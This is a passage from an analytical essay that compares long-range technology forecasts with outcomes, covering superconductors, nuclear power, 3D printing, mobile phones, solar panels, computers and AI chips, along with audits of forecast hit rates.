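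An early report, the Office of Technology Assessment's *High-Temperature Superconductivity in Perspective* (1990), was more cautious. It estimated that wide commercial use was 10 to 20 years away, and that uses in electric power and transport would take more than 15 years "if they are feasible at all". Even 20 years proved too short. The report reasoned that a room-temperature superconductor would hardly improve the prospects of magnetically levitated trains in the United States, because most of the cost lies in the land and the guideway. The same reasoning applied to robots, whose price was less than half the cost of installing them. The report also noted that few people in 1979 could have predicted that medical scanners would be the largest commercial use of superconductors ten years later.

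### Nuclear power and the demand for electricity

In the mid-1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, forecast the world's nuclear capacity in 2000. Capacity is the most power that plants can produce at once, and a large reactor provides about one gigawatt. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm, gives a reference case of 3,600 gigawatts, excluding mainland China, and a "hypothetical" maximum of 5,300. World capacity was 92 gigawatts in 1975 and, according to the IAEA, 351 at the end of 2000, so the reference case was 10.3 times the actual figure.

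The US Atomic Energy Commission's December 1974 forecast gave a range of 2,450 to 3,950 gigawatts, but even the minimum was seven times the actual figure.

Goodman and Krymm had a strong economic argument for nuclear power. The price of oil had quadrupled within three months in the winter of 1973–74. They calculated that reactor fuel would cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.6 cents for oil, so a nuclear plant would recover its extra construction cost in three or four years. They also listed obstacles that might outweigh this advantage, including the difficulty of raising capital at high interest rates, licensing, and public worry about safety. They lowered their reference case to account for these obstacles, but could not quantify several of them.

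They also knew how unstable such forecasts were. They list eight forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980, made between 1962 and 1974. The figure rose from 40 gigawatts in 1962 to 151 in 1971, then fell to 102 in 1974. At the start of 1979 the United States had 49.7 gigawatts. The 1962 forecast was the closest, even though later forecasters had up to twelve more years of experience with commercial reactors.

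The world total was a sum of national figures produced in different ways. For the industrial democracies, Goodman and Krymm used analyses by national experts. For developing countries, they extended the results of an IAEA survey of eleven countries to the rest. For the Soviet Union, they partly extrapolated the past relationship between its nuclear programme and the American one, so an error in the American forecast carried over to the Soviet one. They warned that simply adding the figures ignores how one country's plans affect another's.

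Five years later the IAEA had cut its forecast by more than half. *Nuclear Power Development*, by Krymm and Charpentier, gives 1,030 to 1,650 gigawatts for 2000, which was still 2.9 to 4.7 times the actual capacity. Nuclear capacity equals total generating capacity multiplied by the nuclear share, so the revision can be split into changes in those two factors.

| Forecast for 2000 | Total capacity | Nuclear share | Nuclear capacity |
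|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 1974–75 | about 9,000 GW | about 40% | 3,600 GW |
| Made in 1980 | 5,230–6,200 GW | 20–27% | 1,030–1,650 GW |

At the midpoint of each range, the expected electricity total fell by a factor of 1.6 and the nuclear share by a factor of 1.7. Together, these two moderate corrections cut the nuclear forecast by more than 60 percent.

Electricity demand was weaker than forecast because the high oil prices that made reactors attractive also made people use less energy. Before the oil crisis, forecasters expected electricity use to grow by 7 or 8 percent a year until the end of the century. In industrialised countries it grew by about 3 percent a year from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, according to Semenov, Dastidar and colleagues in *Growth projections and development trends for nuclear power*. After 25 years, demand growing at 7 percent a year would be 2.6 times as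 high as demand growing at 3 percent. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences also compared several energy models from the early 1970s and found that all of them greatly overestimated American energy demand in 2000, because they extended trends from years of cheap oil.

Slower growth in demand explains only part of the error. A factor of about 4 would remain even if the factor of 2.6 had applied everywhere, and it did not, because developing countries kept growing at almost 7 percent. Reactors also made up a much smaller share of new capacity than expected. Krymm and Charpentier argued that neither economics nor technical problems could explain this, and blamed "human and political factors" such as public opposition. Semenov and colleagues also pointed to public concern, and to the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. But all of them wrote for an agency that promotes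 nuclear power, and politics and economics are harder to separate than Krymm and Charpentier suggested, since they acknowledged that stricter standards had sharply raised construction costs. Slow growth in demand also weakens the economic case for a plant that takes many years to build, since its owner may not need the power when it is ready.

Reactor orders fell before the forecasts did. Utilities ordered 52 reactors in 1974, 32 in 1975, 20 in 1976, 12 in 1977 and 9 in 1978, a drop of more than 80 percent. Krymm and Charpentier printed these numbers beside their forecast. The orders they list up to 1978 add up to roughly 370 gigawatts, so reaching even 1,030 gigawatts by 2000 would have required another 660. If a reactor takes about ten years from order to operation, utilities would have had to order 55 gigawatts a year from 1979 to 1990, slightly more than in the record year of 1974.

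A 1980 forecast that counted only the reactors already on order would have come very close to the actual 351 gigawatts. That would have been partly luck, since utilities cancelled some of those reactors and later ordered others. But the calculation shows how much of the official forecast depended on a recovery that had not begun.

Other industries used the nuclear forecast to plan their own capacity. Goodman and Krymm calculated from the reference case that annual uranium demand outside the communist countries would grow from 19,000 tonnes in 1975 to 258,000 in 2000, and that known reserves of cheap ore would be almost exhausted by 1990. A mining company that relied on these figures would have made the same mistake as the reactor builders, even without a forecast of its own.

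### Rival forecasts for 3D printing

A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital design. In May 2013 the consulting firm Lux Research forecast that the 3D printing market would be worth 8.4 billion dollars in 2025. A month later Wohlers Associates, a 3D printing consultancy, forecast 6.5 billion for 2019. 3D Printing Journal's *AM market forecasts from 12 years ago* looks back at these forecasts and gives the market's present size as 12 to 22 billion dollars. Lux's forecast was therefore too low, with a forecast ratio between 0.38 and 0.70.

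Wohlers put the 2012 market at 2.2 billion dollars, almost three times Lux's estimate of 777 million. Lux expected the market to grow nearly elevenfold by 2025, or about 20 percent a year. The same growth from Wohlers' starting figure gives 23.8 billion, slightly more than the highest current estimate. If the current estimates define the market as broadly as Wohlers did, Lux expected too much growth, but its total was still too low because it started from a narrower market. Wohlers' forecast implied growth of about 15 percent a year between 2015 and 2019. Extending it at that rate to 2025 gives about 15 billion, within the range of current estimates.

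In October 2014 the research firm Gartner forecast that sales of 3D printers would reach 217,350 in 2015. A year later it estimated 2015 sales at 244,533, so the forecast was only 11 percent too low. Its forecasts for four years ahead were much too high. In 2014 it forecast sales of 2.3 million in 2018, and in 2015 it forecast 5.6 million in 2019. According to 3D Printing Journal, annual sales did not pass 1 million until 2022 or 2023, so the two forecasts were more than 2.3 and 5.6 times actual sales. Annual sales were still below 2 million when the journal looked back, so the forecast for 2018 was at least seven years early.

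Both of Gartner's longer forecasts required sales to more than double every year for four years. Gartner estimated that sales had risen 91 percent in 2014 and 126 percent in 2015, so it had evidence for such growth, but only from a period when the industry was selling tens or hundreds of thousands of machines. American robot sales followed a similar path in the 1980s, matching the forecast for 1984 and then falling far behind it.

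Lux and Gartner missed in opposite directions on the same industry. Lux forecast revenue, and Gartner forecast the number of machines sold. An industry can sell far fewer machines than expected and still bring in more revenue than expected if customers buy expensive machines or spend heavily on materials and services.

### Products that changed after the forecast

Market research firms seldom publish comparisons of their old forecasts with the results, but IDTechEx did so in *Lessons From a Decade in Wearables* (2021). It compares the firm's 2016 forecast for wearable electronics, such as smartwatches and fitness trackers, with its 2021 data. The comparison covers only five years, and IDTechEx is judging its own work, but it shows separate errors that would not be visible in a single total.

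For smartwatches, the firm predicted the number sold fairly well but expected prices to drop, as they had for fitness trackers. Prices stayed high, so revenue was higher than expected. The forecast was furthest off for wireless earphones. In early 2016 they were mostly prototypes, and the forecast contained little more than basic data on headphones and hearing aids. Apple launched its AirPods at the end of that year, and wireless earphones became the dominant kind of headphone.

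IDTechEx responded by expanding its coverage from 35 product types to 55. It had good reason to, but the wider definition makes the old total hard to score. If wireless earphones count as wearables, the 2016 forecast left out a large part of the market. If they don't, the scorer has to reconstruct a market that the firm no longer measures. IDTechEx says that errors in different products tended to cancel out in the total, but that would not have helped someone who used the forecast to invest in one of those products.

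Virtual and augmented reality headsets are the clearest case of missing demand. IDTechEx recalls that other companies' forecasts for them often ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. IDTechEx itself had expected a slow start because there was little to watch or play on the headsets and the devices had many limitations. Five years and billions of dollars of investment later, it still described the sector as in its infancy. The investment showed that suppliers believed in the product, but that is weaker evidence of demand than customers' purchases. IDTechEx does not identify the rival forecasts or give their target dates, so we cannot calculate a ratio of forecast to outcome.

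McKinsey estimated a value of up to 33 trillion dollars a year by 2025. That date has arrived, but we cannot calculate a ratio for this forecast either, because it includes benefits that never appear as revenue. The estimate is also an upper limit, so a much smaller outcome would not prove it wrong. Readers can check how many robots factories bought in 2025, but that would not show whether McKinsey was right about the robots' value to everyone.

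### Ratios and causes

The table lists the forecasts that have both a figure and a usable outcome to compare it with. The ratios are for different quantities, including revenue, generating capacity and yearly unit sales, and Gartner's forecasts were for only four years ahead.

| Forecast | Made | Forecast figure | Outcome | Forecast ratio | Main cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conectus: superconductor market, 2020 | 1998 | $45 billion | $5.7 billion | 7.9 | Wire stayed too expensive, so few buyers switched |
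| Mulholland and colleagues: US superconducting power equipment, 2017 | about 2001 | $379 million | under $67 million | over 5.7 | The same |
| Goodman and Krymm: nuclear capacity, 2000 | 1974–75 | 3,600 GW | 351 GW | 10.3 | Electricity demand slowed, and reactors won a smaller share of it |
| Krymm and Charpentier: nuclear capacity, 2000 | 1980 | 1,030–1,650 GW | 351 GW | 2.9–4.7 | Orders did not recover |
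| Gartner: 3D printers sold, 2018 | 2014 | 2.3 million | under 1 million | over 2.3 | Early growth did not last |
| Gartner: 3D printers sold, 2019 | 2015 | 5.6 million | under 1 million | over 5.6 | The same |
| Lux: 3D printing market, 2025 | 2013 | $8.4 billion | $12–22 billion | 0.38–0.70 | Narrow definition of the market |

Most of these forecasts were too high because they overestimated the share of possible buyers who would buy. Forecasters seldom got the number of possible buyers badly wrong, since utilities, factories and hospitals are easy to count in advance. Predicting how many of them would choose the new product required knowing its future price, the price of the alternatives and how urgently buyers would need either.

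The ratios in the table do not show how often long-range forecasts fail or by how much they usually miss. Writers tend to revisit forecasts whose failure was spectacular or instructive, and they rarely write about one that was 20 percent too high. An average of the ratios would therefore mainly reflect which forecasts people remember.

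## Forecasts that came out too low

Forecasters have also underestimated new technologies, in some cases by more than a factor of 50. The best-known examples are mobile phones and solar panels. These cases are as unrepresentative as the failures in the previous section. But a reader who knew only those failures would discount every large forecast, which would have been a mistake for mobile phones and solar panels.

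### Mobile phones

In November 1980 the trade magazine *Electronic Business* published a projection from Motorola, where Martin Cooper had invented the hand-held mobile phone seven years earlier. Motorola projected that ten large American markets would have 207,399 wireless phones in 2000, as Time's *Shocker* recounts. At the end of that year the whole country had 109.5 million subscribers, according to the Federal Communications Commission.

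Time calls this 400 times Motorola's figure. The ratio is closer to 530, but neither number is a fair measure of the error, because both compare a projection for ten markets with a count for the whole country. It is also unclear whether Motorola meant subscribers, phones sold in 2000 or all phones sold by then. Even if the ten markets had only a tenth of the country's subscribers, they had 11 million, more than 50 times the projection.

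A more famous forecast was 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. In the usual story, AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, hired McKinsey in about 1980 to estimate the market and stayed out of it because the estimate was so low. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* applies the figure to the United States, while the newsletter So What? applies it to the whole world. The author Salim Ismail, in a quotation on Quotewise, gives the figure as "fewer than one million" phones.

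*McCaw/AT&T History*, an unsigned company history, credits the figure to AT&T itself. In this version, Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable television company, found it in 1981 in papers that AT&T had filed with the FCC. This version is more specific than the other accounts about who found the number and where, but it does not identify the filing. The other accounts don't cite a document either, and no original from McKinsey or AT&T appears to be publicly available, so the attribution to McKinsey is unproven.

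The claim that AT&T stayed out of the cellular business also fits the record poorly. AT&T asked the FCC for radio spectrum for a new phone network in 1968, according to Invention & Technology's *Hold The Phone*, and received an experimental licence for Chicago in 1977. It lost that business when the government broke up the company and its cellular operation went to the local telephone companies. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn’t* (1999) quotes an employee who nearly cried at the news.

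If the figure is genuine, its forecast ratio is 0.008, meaning it was more than 100 times too low. McCaw nevertheless took it as a reason to invest, because even that forecast was high enough to make the early licences look cheap. They then cost about $4.50 per inhabitant of the area they covered, and he used AT&T's data to project the cash flows that persuaded banks to lend against them. In 1989 his company paid $350 per inhabitant to take over a rival.

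Later forecasts were closer. In the Fortune article *Mobile phones*, Leinster (1984) predicted nearly a million American subscribers by 1990. He meant this as a minimum because it assumed that prices would not fall, and he thought they probably would. According to Gregson, in *Cellular licenses*, the industry reached a million subscribers in October 1987. Leinster also quoted estimates that the industry would bring in $12 billion a year by 1994, a third of it from calls.

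The FCC's *Annual Report and Analysis of Competitive Market Conditions* (1995) gives actual subscriber numbers and service revenue up to 1994, along with the FCC's own forecast for 2000.

| Forecast | Made | Figure | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T or McKinsey: US subscribers, 2000 | about 1980 | 900,000 | 109.5 million | 0.008 |
| Leinster: US subscribers, 1990 | 1984 | nearly 1 million | 5.3 million | 0.19 |
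| Estimates quoted by Leinster: revenue from calls, 1994 | 1984 | $4 billion | $14.2 billion | 0.28 |
| FCC: US subscribers, 2000 | 1994 | 54 million | 109.5 million | 0.49 |

Consumer prices rose by a little over 40 percent between 1984 and 1994, so the ratio for revenue is about 0.4 after adjusting for inflation.

The FCC had ten years of subscriber counts when it forecast 54 million subscribers for 2000. Reaching that number required growth of 14 percent a year from the end of 1994, although the number of subscribers had never grown by less than 43 percent in a year. Actual growth averaged 29 percent. Extending the recent rate of about 45 percent would have given 224 million subscribers in 2000, which is too high by a factor of two, the same factor by which the FCC's forecast was too low. Private analysts also forecast too few subscribers. RCR Wireless reports that in 1993 they expected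 up to 25 million by 1997, but the industry announced its 25 millionth subscriber in February 1995.

### From the car to the pocket

The early forecasters were estimating demand for car phones. In the early 1970s, these phones came with a 40-pound box in the boot and usually cost more than $1,000, plus fees that could exceed $100 a month. The 1980 article with Motorola's projection predicted that car phones would make up most of the market. Cooper told Tristram in *Everyone Is Wrong* that AT&T had the same idea.

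Leinster reports that by 1984 a car phone cost about $2,500 to buy and install. Service in Chicago and Washington cost $22 to $25 a month, plus 22 to 45 cents a minute for calls. The only portable phone cost more than $4,000. At those prices the buyers were rich or could deduct the cost as a business expense, so a forecast of a million subscribers was not unreasonably low.

The product then changed from a car phone to a pocket phone, which affected every factor in the revenue calculation. A car phone is useful to people who drive a lot, and a household needs at most one per car, whereas almost anyone can use a pocket phone and each person needs one. The analyst Herschel Shosteck, quoted in RCR Wireless' *Marketing mired in miscues*, said the mass market arrived only when phones became smaller and "idiot proof".

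Service also became cheaper. The average monthly bill fell from $95 in 1988 to about $40 in 1999, according to SBN Online. Competition was part of the reason. The FCC at first licensed two cellular companies in each area, and in the 1990s it auctioned much more spectrum to new ones. By 2000 three quarters of Americans lived where at least five operators competed, and prices fell by 12.3 percent that year. Vanston and Rogers, two telecommunications forecasters, wrote in 1995 that operators had sold cellular service as a premium niche product, partly because they had little capacity and few competitors.

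Because prices fell, revenue grew more slowly than the number of subscribers. Between 1990 and 2000, the number of American subscribers grew 21-fold, while revenue grew 12-fold.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook* that sets out several scenarios for the energy system. The 2010 edition implied that the world would have about 85 gigawatts of solar panels at the end of 2017, according to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). That was 0.21 times the actual figure of 402 gigawatts. The same edition put nuclear capacity in 2017 at 470 gigawatts, 1.3 times the actual 353.

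Later IEA outlooks repeated the error. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the pattern in energy researcher Auke Hoekstra's plot of successive outlooks against actual installations. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data and then projected roughly constant yearly installations. In the 2018 edition's central scenario, installations fell to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world had already installed about 99 gigawatts in 2017. In 2024 it installed 593 gigawatts, 6.6 times the figure projected for 2035.

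The IEA replies that critics misunderstand the outlook, which contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions". Its central scenario shows what would follow from governments' stated policies. If governments then adopt stronger policies, the scenario's condition has not been met, so the scenario was not wrong. Governments did adopt stronger policies. Gabbatiss (2022) reports in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* that when the IEA made its largest upward revision for renewables in 2022, it pointed to a wave of new policies.

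The reply does not account for the whole error. In pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), Hoekstra objects that it implies governments added large unplanned subsidies every year, which they did not always do. Koomey points to a contradiction in the scenarios. If policy had caused the rapid growth of the past decade, keeping the policy should have kept installations growing, yet the IEA projected that they would level off at once. Solar panels had also become 20 to 25 percent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, so even constant sales would have kept lowering the price. Koomey suspects that the IEA's model limited how much solar power the grid could take. He and his colleagues had found similar arbitrary limits on wind power in an American government model.

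The IEA's expectations for renewables rose significantly in 2020, when it changed its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar plants, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*. Because the revision came from a cost assumption, at least part of the earlier underestimate had nothing to do with stated policies.

The IEA also publishes figures that it calls forecasts. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) discusses a 2019 report in which the IEA forecast about 700 gigawatts of new solar capacity between 2019 and 2024. The world installed 85 percent of that amount in 2024 alone. Commercial forecasts were also too low. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie predicted in 2019 that yearly installations would peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, which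 is about a fifth of what the world installed in 2024.

Some critics accuse the IEA of political bias. Hans-Josef Fell, president of the Energy Watch Group, told DW that the agency acts for governments committed to fossil fuels. Bias may have contributed, but it cannot be the main explanation, because organisations with the opposite sympathies also made forecasts that were too low. Greenpeace's solar projections, for example, were consistently too low, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*.

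In a 2025 column for pv magazine, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland report that they studied every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 and found that the agency had been largely right about total energy demand but had greatly underestimated solar power. A manufacturer that relied on the outlooks to plan a panel factory would have built far too small, even though they would have served a government well in planning its total energy supply. The researchers' own projection of 63,400 gigawatts of solar capacity, about four times the highest figure in any of the outlooks, cannot be checked yet.

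### Computers

IBM showed the plans for one computer model, the 701, to some 20 potential customers. It expected five orders and received 18. A remark often used to illustrate underestimation, that there was a world market for about five computers, is attributed to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, in 1943. IBM says the quotation garbles what his son told shareholders about the 701 in 1953.

In 2004, Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho tested whether the computer's success really was unforeseen. Schnaars had argued in a 1989 book that most forecasts for new products are far too optimistic, and the computer looked like the obvious exception. The two read assessments of the computer's prospects published from the mid-1940s to 1964, by which time it was clearly a commercial success. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* reproduces their abstract and summarises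 the results.

Schnaars and Carvalho found three phases in experts' forecasts for computers. In the 1940s experts were pessimistic, and this was the only period in which they failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives. Expectations became wildly optimistic in the 1950s and were realistic from 1958. The later forecasters predicted steep growth, and Schnaars and Carvalho conclude that they avoided embarrassment only because sales rose just as steeply.

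The optimists of the 1950s may have reasoned no better about computers than those who expected American factories to fill with robots in the 1980s, but computer sales did soar. Wildly optimistic forecasts are usually wrong, yet a reader who rejected all of them would have rejected the ones for computers. According to the society's article, AT&T greatly overestimated demand for its Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, and greatly underestimated demand for mobile phones.

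### Artificial intelligence

The most recent underestimates concern AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts of AI revenue and capability. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

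The superforecasters expected the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached 100 billion by July. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds the past year's actual sales when a company is growing fast. Some forecasts of capability were much further off. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

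The company leaders had the strongest interest in high expectations, and their forecasts were the closest. But for robots, the forecast from the head of the largest manufacturer was among the least accurate. A forecaster's stake in the outcome is a reason to examine the figure, but it is not a guide to the size of the error.

*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) reviews forecasts for the chips and data centres that AI runs on, including some by Creative Strategies, the market research firm where Bajarin works. He separates actual results from cases in which analysts have merely raised their forecasts, since only a result can prove an old forecast wrong. Three of the forecasts have full-year results.

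| Forecast | Made | Forecast figure | Actual sales | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer chips, 2024 | January 2024 | $645 billion | $630.5 billion | 1.02 |
| All computer chips, 2025 | January 2024 | $718 billion | $795.6 billion | 0.90 |
| Memory chips, 2024 | late 2023 | $130 billion | $165 billion | 0.79 |

These errors are small compared with those for phones and solar panels, and forecasts for AI chips seem to have missed by much more. A June 2023 forecast put the whole market for AI computing chips at 125 billion dollars in 2027. In a single quarter of its 2027 financial year, the chip maker Nvidia had data-centre revenue of 75.2 billion dollars, 60 percent of the forecast for the full year. The comparison is rough because Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment and complete systems, but four such quarters would come to 2.4 times the forecast.

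One forecast from March 2023 was too low because it missed how much computing people would need to run large AI models once they were built. It assumed that companies would build 40 to 60 of these models over the next one to two years, and estimated how many chips that would take. Bajarin thinks the largest oversight was AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and need a great deal of computing.

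Analysts also made one forecast that was too high, for how widely companies would use AI. A survey of technology executives had pointed to nearly universal use by the end of 2024. A 2024 survey found that 52 percent of respondents had at least one AI application running, but only 10 percent used AI in production at scale. Companies spent more on AI than forecasters expected but changed their operations more slowly.

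None of this evidence tests long-range forecasting. Todd's forecasts covered 18 months, and the ones in the table covered two years at most. For 2027 and 2030, Bajarin's review mostly compares old forecasts with newer ones, which may also be wrong. Early American robot sales also matched an optimistic forecast that later proved far too high.

The AI industry's spending also produces part of the growth that these figures measure. Bajarin's firm projects that capital spending by seven large companies will reach 1.18 trillion dollars in 2027. Their spending on chips becomes revenue for Nvidia and the memory makers. They buy chips because they expect demand for AI to grow, so chip sales reflect their expectations as well as current use. General Motors played a similar role in the robot market, which slumped when the company cut its orders. AI developers do have paying customers, with 100 billion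 dollars of annualised revenue, but chip sales could still fall sharply if a few buyers cut their budgets, even while more people were using AI.

### What forecasters could have known

Mobile phones and solar panels became much cheaper, and people found uses for phones and AI chips that the early forecasters had left out. It would be useful to know whether anyone could have foreseen these changes.

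Some forecasters had reason to expect prices to fall. Leinster wrote in 1984 that phone prices would probably drop, and he quoted the head of the electronics retailer Tandy, who thought they might halve within two years. Yet Leinster assumed constant prices when he forecast nearly a million subscribers, and he gave no figure for what would happen if prices fell. The IEA had decades of data on the falling cost of solar panels.

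Expecting lower prices is not enough to get a forecast right, however, since the superconductor forecasters expected them too and were wrong. The difference was visible at the time, as solar panels had already become steadily cheaper as factories made more of them, while nobody had yet made the cheaper kind of superconducting tape in quantity. Falling prices do not explain the underestimates for chips, because Bajarin expects the number of chips sold to rise by only 25 to 30 percent between 2025 and 2028 while the average price nearly triples.

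New uses are harder to predict. The FCC wrote in 1995 that nobody in 1981 had foreseen how popular mobile phones would become. Invention & Technology argues that even Motorola's Martin Cooper did not expect many consumers to carry a phone. In its account, Motorola staged the first public demonstration in 1973 mainly to keep the FCC from granting AT&T a monopoly. But Cooper told RCR Wireless in 1999 that he had predicted portable phones would outnumber car phones within five years of the commercial launch.

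He may remember himself as more farsighted than he was, but he was already predicting thousand-dollar portables in 1984. An executive at the telephone company MCI also said that year that portables were the future. A reader of Leinster's article in 1984 could therefore have considered a market for pocket phones. But the article also suggested printing stock prices in the car and a burglar alarm that would phone the police, and nothing in it showed which ideas would matter.

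Unmet demand was a more practical clue that a forecast was too low. At the end of 1983, New York's old car phone service had only 12 channels and several hundred subscribers, who often had to wait for a free line and could barely hear each other, yet at least 2,000 people were on the waiting list. In Chicago, the first city with a commercial cellular network, the operator expected 7,000 to 10,000 subscribers in the first year, and 4,000 to 5,000 people ordered the service within a week, according to Gregson. By contrast, robot makers in 1983 and reactor builders in 1980 were short of orders.

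By this measure, AI chips look more like phones than robots. In July 2026 TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, said its capacity to package them was still tight enough to limit its customers' growth. But shortages can end, and so can early booms like the one in 3D printers. And no one could have told from New York's phone waiting list whether the country would eventually have a million subscribers or a hundred million.

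## Audits of hundreds of forecasts

Audits are less biased than hand-picked cases because they start from the forecasts rather than their outcomes. The auditor collects forecasts from a set of documents, applies one rule for what counts as a success, and reports the hit rate. In audits of long-range technology forecasts, hit rates have ranged from 14 to 76 percent. Much of that spread comes from the rules the auditors chose. Most audits scored forecasts of whether something would exist rather than how much of it people would buy.

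### Growth markets in the business press

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, came closest to auditing market forecasts. He reviewed predictions of growth markets with Conrad Berenson in 1986 and returned to the subject in a 1989 book, *Megamistakes*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* reports that he drew on *Business Week*, *Newsweek*, the *Wall Street Journal*, corporate studies, and *The Year 2000* (1967) by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It puts the share of accurate forecasts at about 20 percent. Management Today's *Back to the future again* (1989) reports his estimate that less than a quarter of predicted growth markets appeared.

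Some of these forecasts included dollar figures. One from 1972 predicted that Goodyear's moving sidewalks would become a $6 billion business in the 1980s. Schnaars also describes a 1969 study for AT&T that predicted 3 million picture telephones in the United States by 1985, bringing in $5 billion.

Schnaars thought that forecasters fell in love with the technology and failed to ask simple questions about the market, such as who the customers were, how many there were, and what the product would give them that they did not already have. They overlooked habits and business practices that customers would have to change. Many forecasts failed because the product did something new but not enough to justify its price. He also blamed the mood of the 1960s, when almost all experts were optimistic and found it hard to think otherwise.

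The picture telephone was expensive, and Schnaars argues that its real competitor was the ordinary telephone. Callers had little need to see each other for routine business and still preferred to meet in person for anything important. Of the four factors in a revenue forecast, the forecasters overestimated the share of possible buyers who would buy, as they did with superconductors.

The 20 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. The book argues from individual examples, which leaves room for choosing memorable failures, and no obvious threshold marks when a growth market has materialised. The verdict on a forecast also depends on when it is scored. In 1968, when businesses used about 4,000 fax machines for correspondence, one executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. Sales took off only in the 1980s and reached nearly 300,000 in 1987. His forecast would have been scored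 as a complete failure in 1980 but as about twenty years early in 1990.

Management Today objected in 1989 that several of the forecasts Schnaars dismissed might still come true, including teleshopping and computer-guided cars. Teleshopping has since come true as online shopping. AT&T's picture telephone market never appeared, although video calls are now common. People make them on phones and computers they bought for other reasons.

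Schnaars found that computers were the only industry in which dazzling predictions had consistently come true. He thought the direction of change mattered more than its speed. Computer costs kept falling and performance kept rising, which brought in more buyers each year. In other industries, change was slower and often reversed direction.

Business journalists did much better over short horizons. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* found that 80 percent of the magazine's outlooks for individual industries correctly predicted the industry's general direction in the coming year. In all five industries the study examined, the specific forecasts were also more accurate on average than a naive method. But random guessing would get the direction right about half the time, and these industries already had customers.

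### Lists of future inventions

*The Year 2000* lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to rate each item on a scale that Muehlhauser describes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant something that might still happen. The other two ratings were for predictions that were wrong or absurd. An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

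About 45 percent of the items passed. The rule made it hard for vague forecasts to pass. If four judges thought an item had come true and gave it a 2, but the other four gave it a 3, it failed with an average of 2.5. The best-rated items included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

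Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts for computers and communications were correct, while none of the other eight fields did better than 50 percent. Much like Schnaars, he attributes the difference to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing, which forecasters could already see in 1967. This explanation is plausible, but the samples are small. The 100 forecasts average about 11 per field, so judging two forecasts differently could change a field's hit rate by almost 20 percentage points.

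Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than their record justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, and Muehlhauser finds evidence in the book against a weaker reading of this statement. They follow the 100 innovations with a list of 25 "less likely" ones, which they describe as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If they thought every item on the first list was likelier than those on the second, they must have given each of the 100 a probability above 83 percent. They also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, a disclaimer that Muehlhauser takes to refer to the book's broad scenarios.

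It is hard to say whether 45 percent is a good result, since nobody in 1967 asked other experts to judge the same list. An older set of predictions did about as well. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Expertise in the specific subject made no difference to accuracy, and general technical expertise made little if any.

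The highest hit rate comes from military forecasts. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements about the year 2020 from 1990s publications, including a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army study and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to judge on a scale from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. The average score was 0.76.

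Kott and Perconti counted a technology as real if, in any technologically developed country, a finished system had passed its qualifying tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. This rule was reasonable because an army may not buy a new weapon until it faces a war, and they wanted to judge predictions about engineering without also judging predictions about politics. The rule suits someone who manages a research budget, but it leaves out the hard part of a market forecast because a single working prototype counts as a complete success.

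Other choices affected the score in both directions. Kott and Perconti removed qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made", which penalized careful forecasters, but also left out statements too vague to assess. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti decided the score, giving extra weight to the judges they considered most knowledgeable. Some statements contradicted each other. For example, one was that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another was that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. At least one of the two was bound to score badly and the other was likely to score well, so such pairs pull the average towards a half.

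Kott and Perconti also give two looser measures. Sixty-six of the 81 statements (81 percent) were at least half true, and at least 72 (89 percent) concerned a field that had made significant advances and was still attracting research money. By the second measure, the overoptimistic forecasts for superconducting power equipment would also count as correct.

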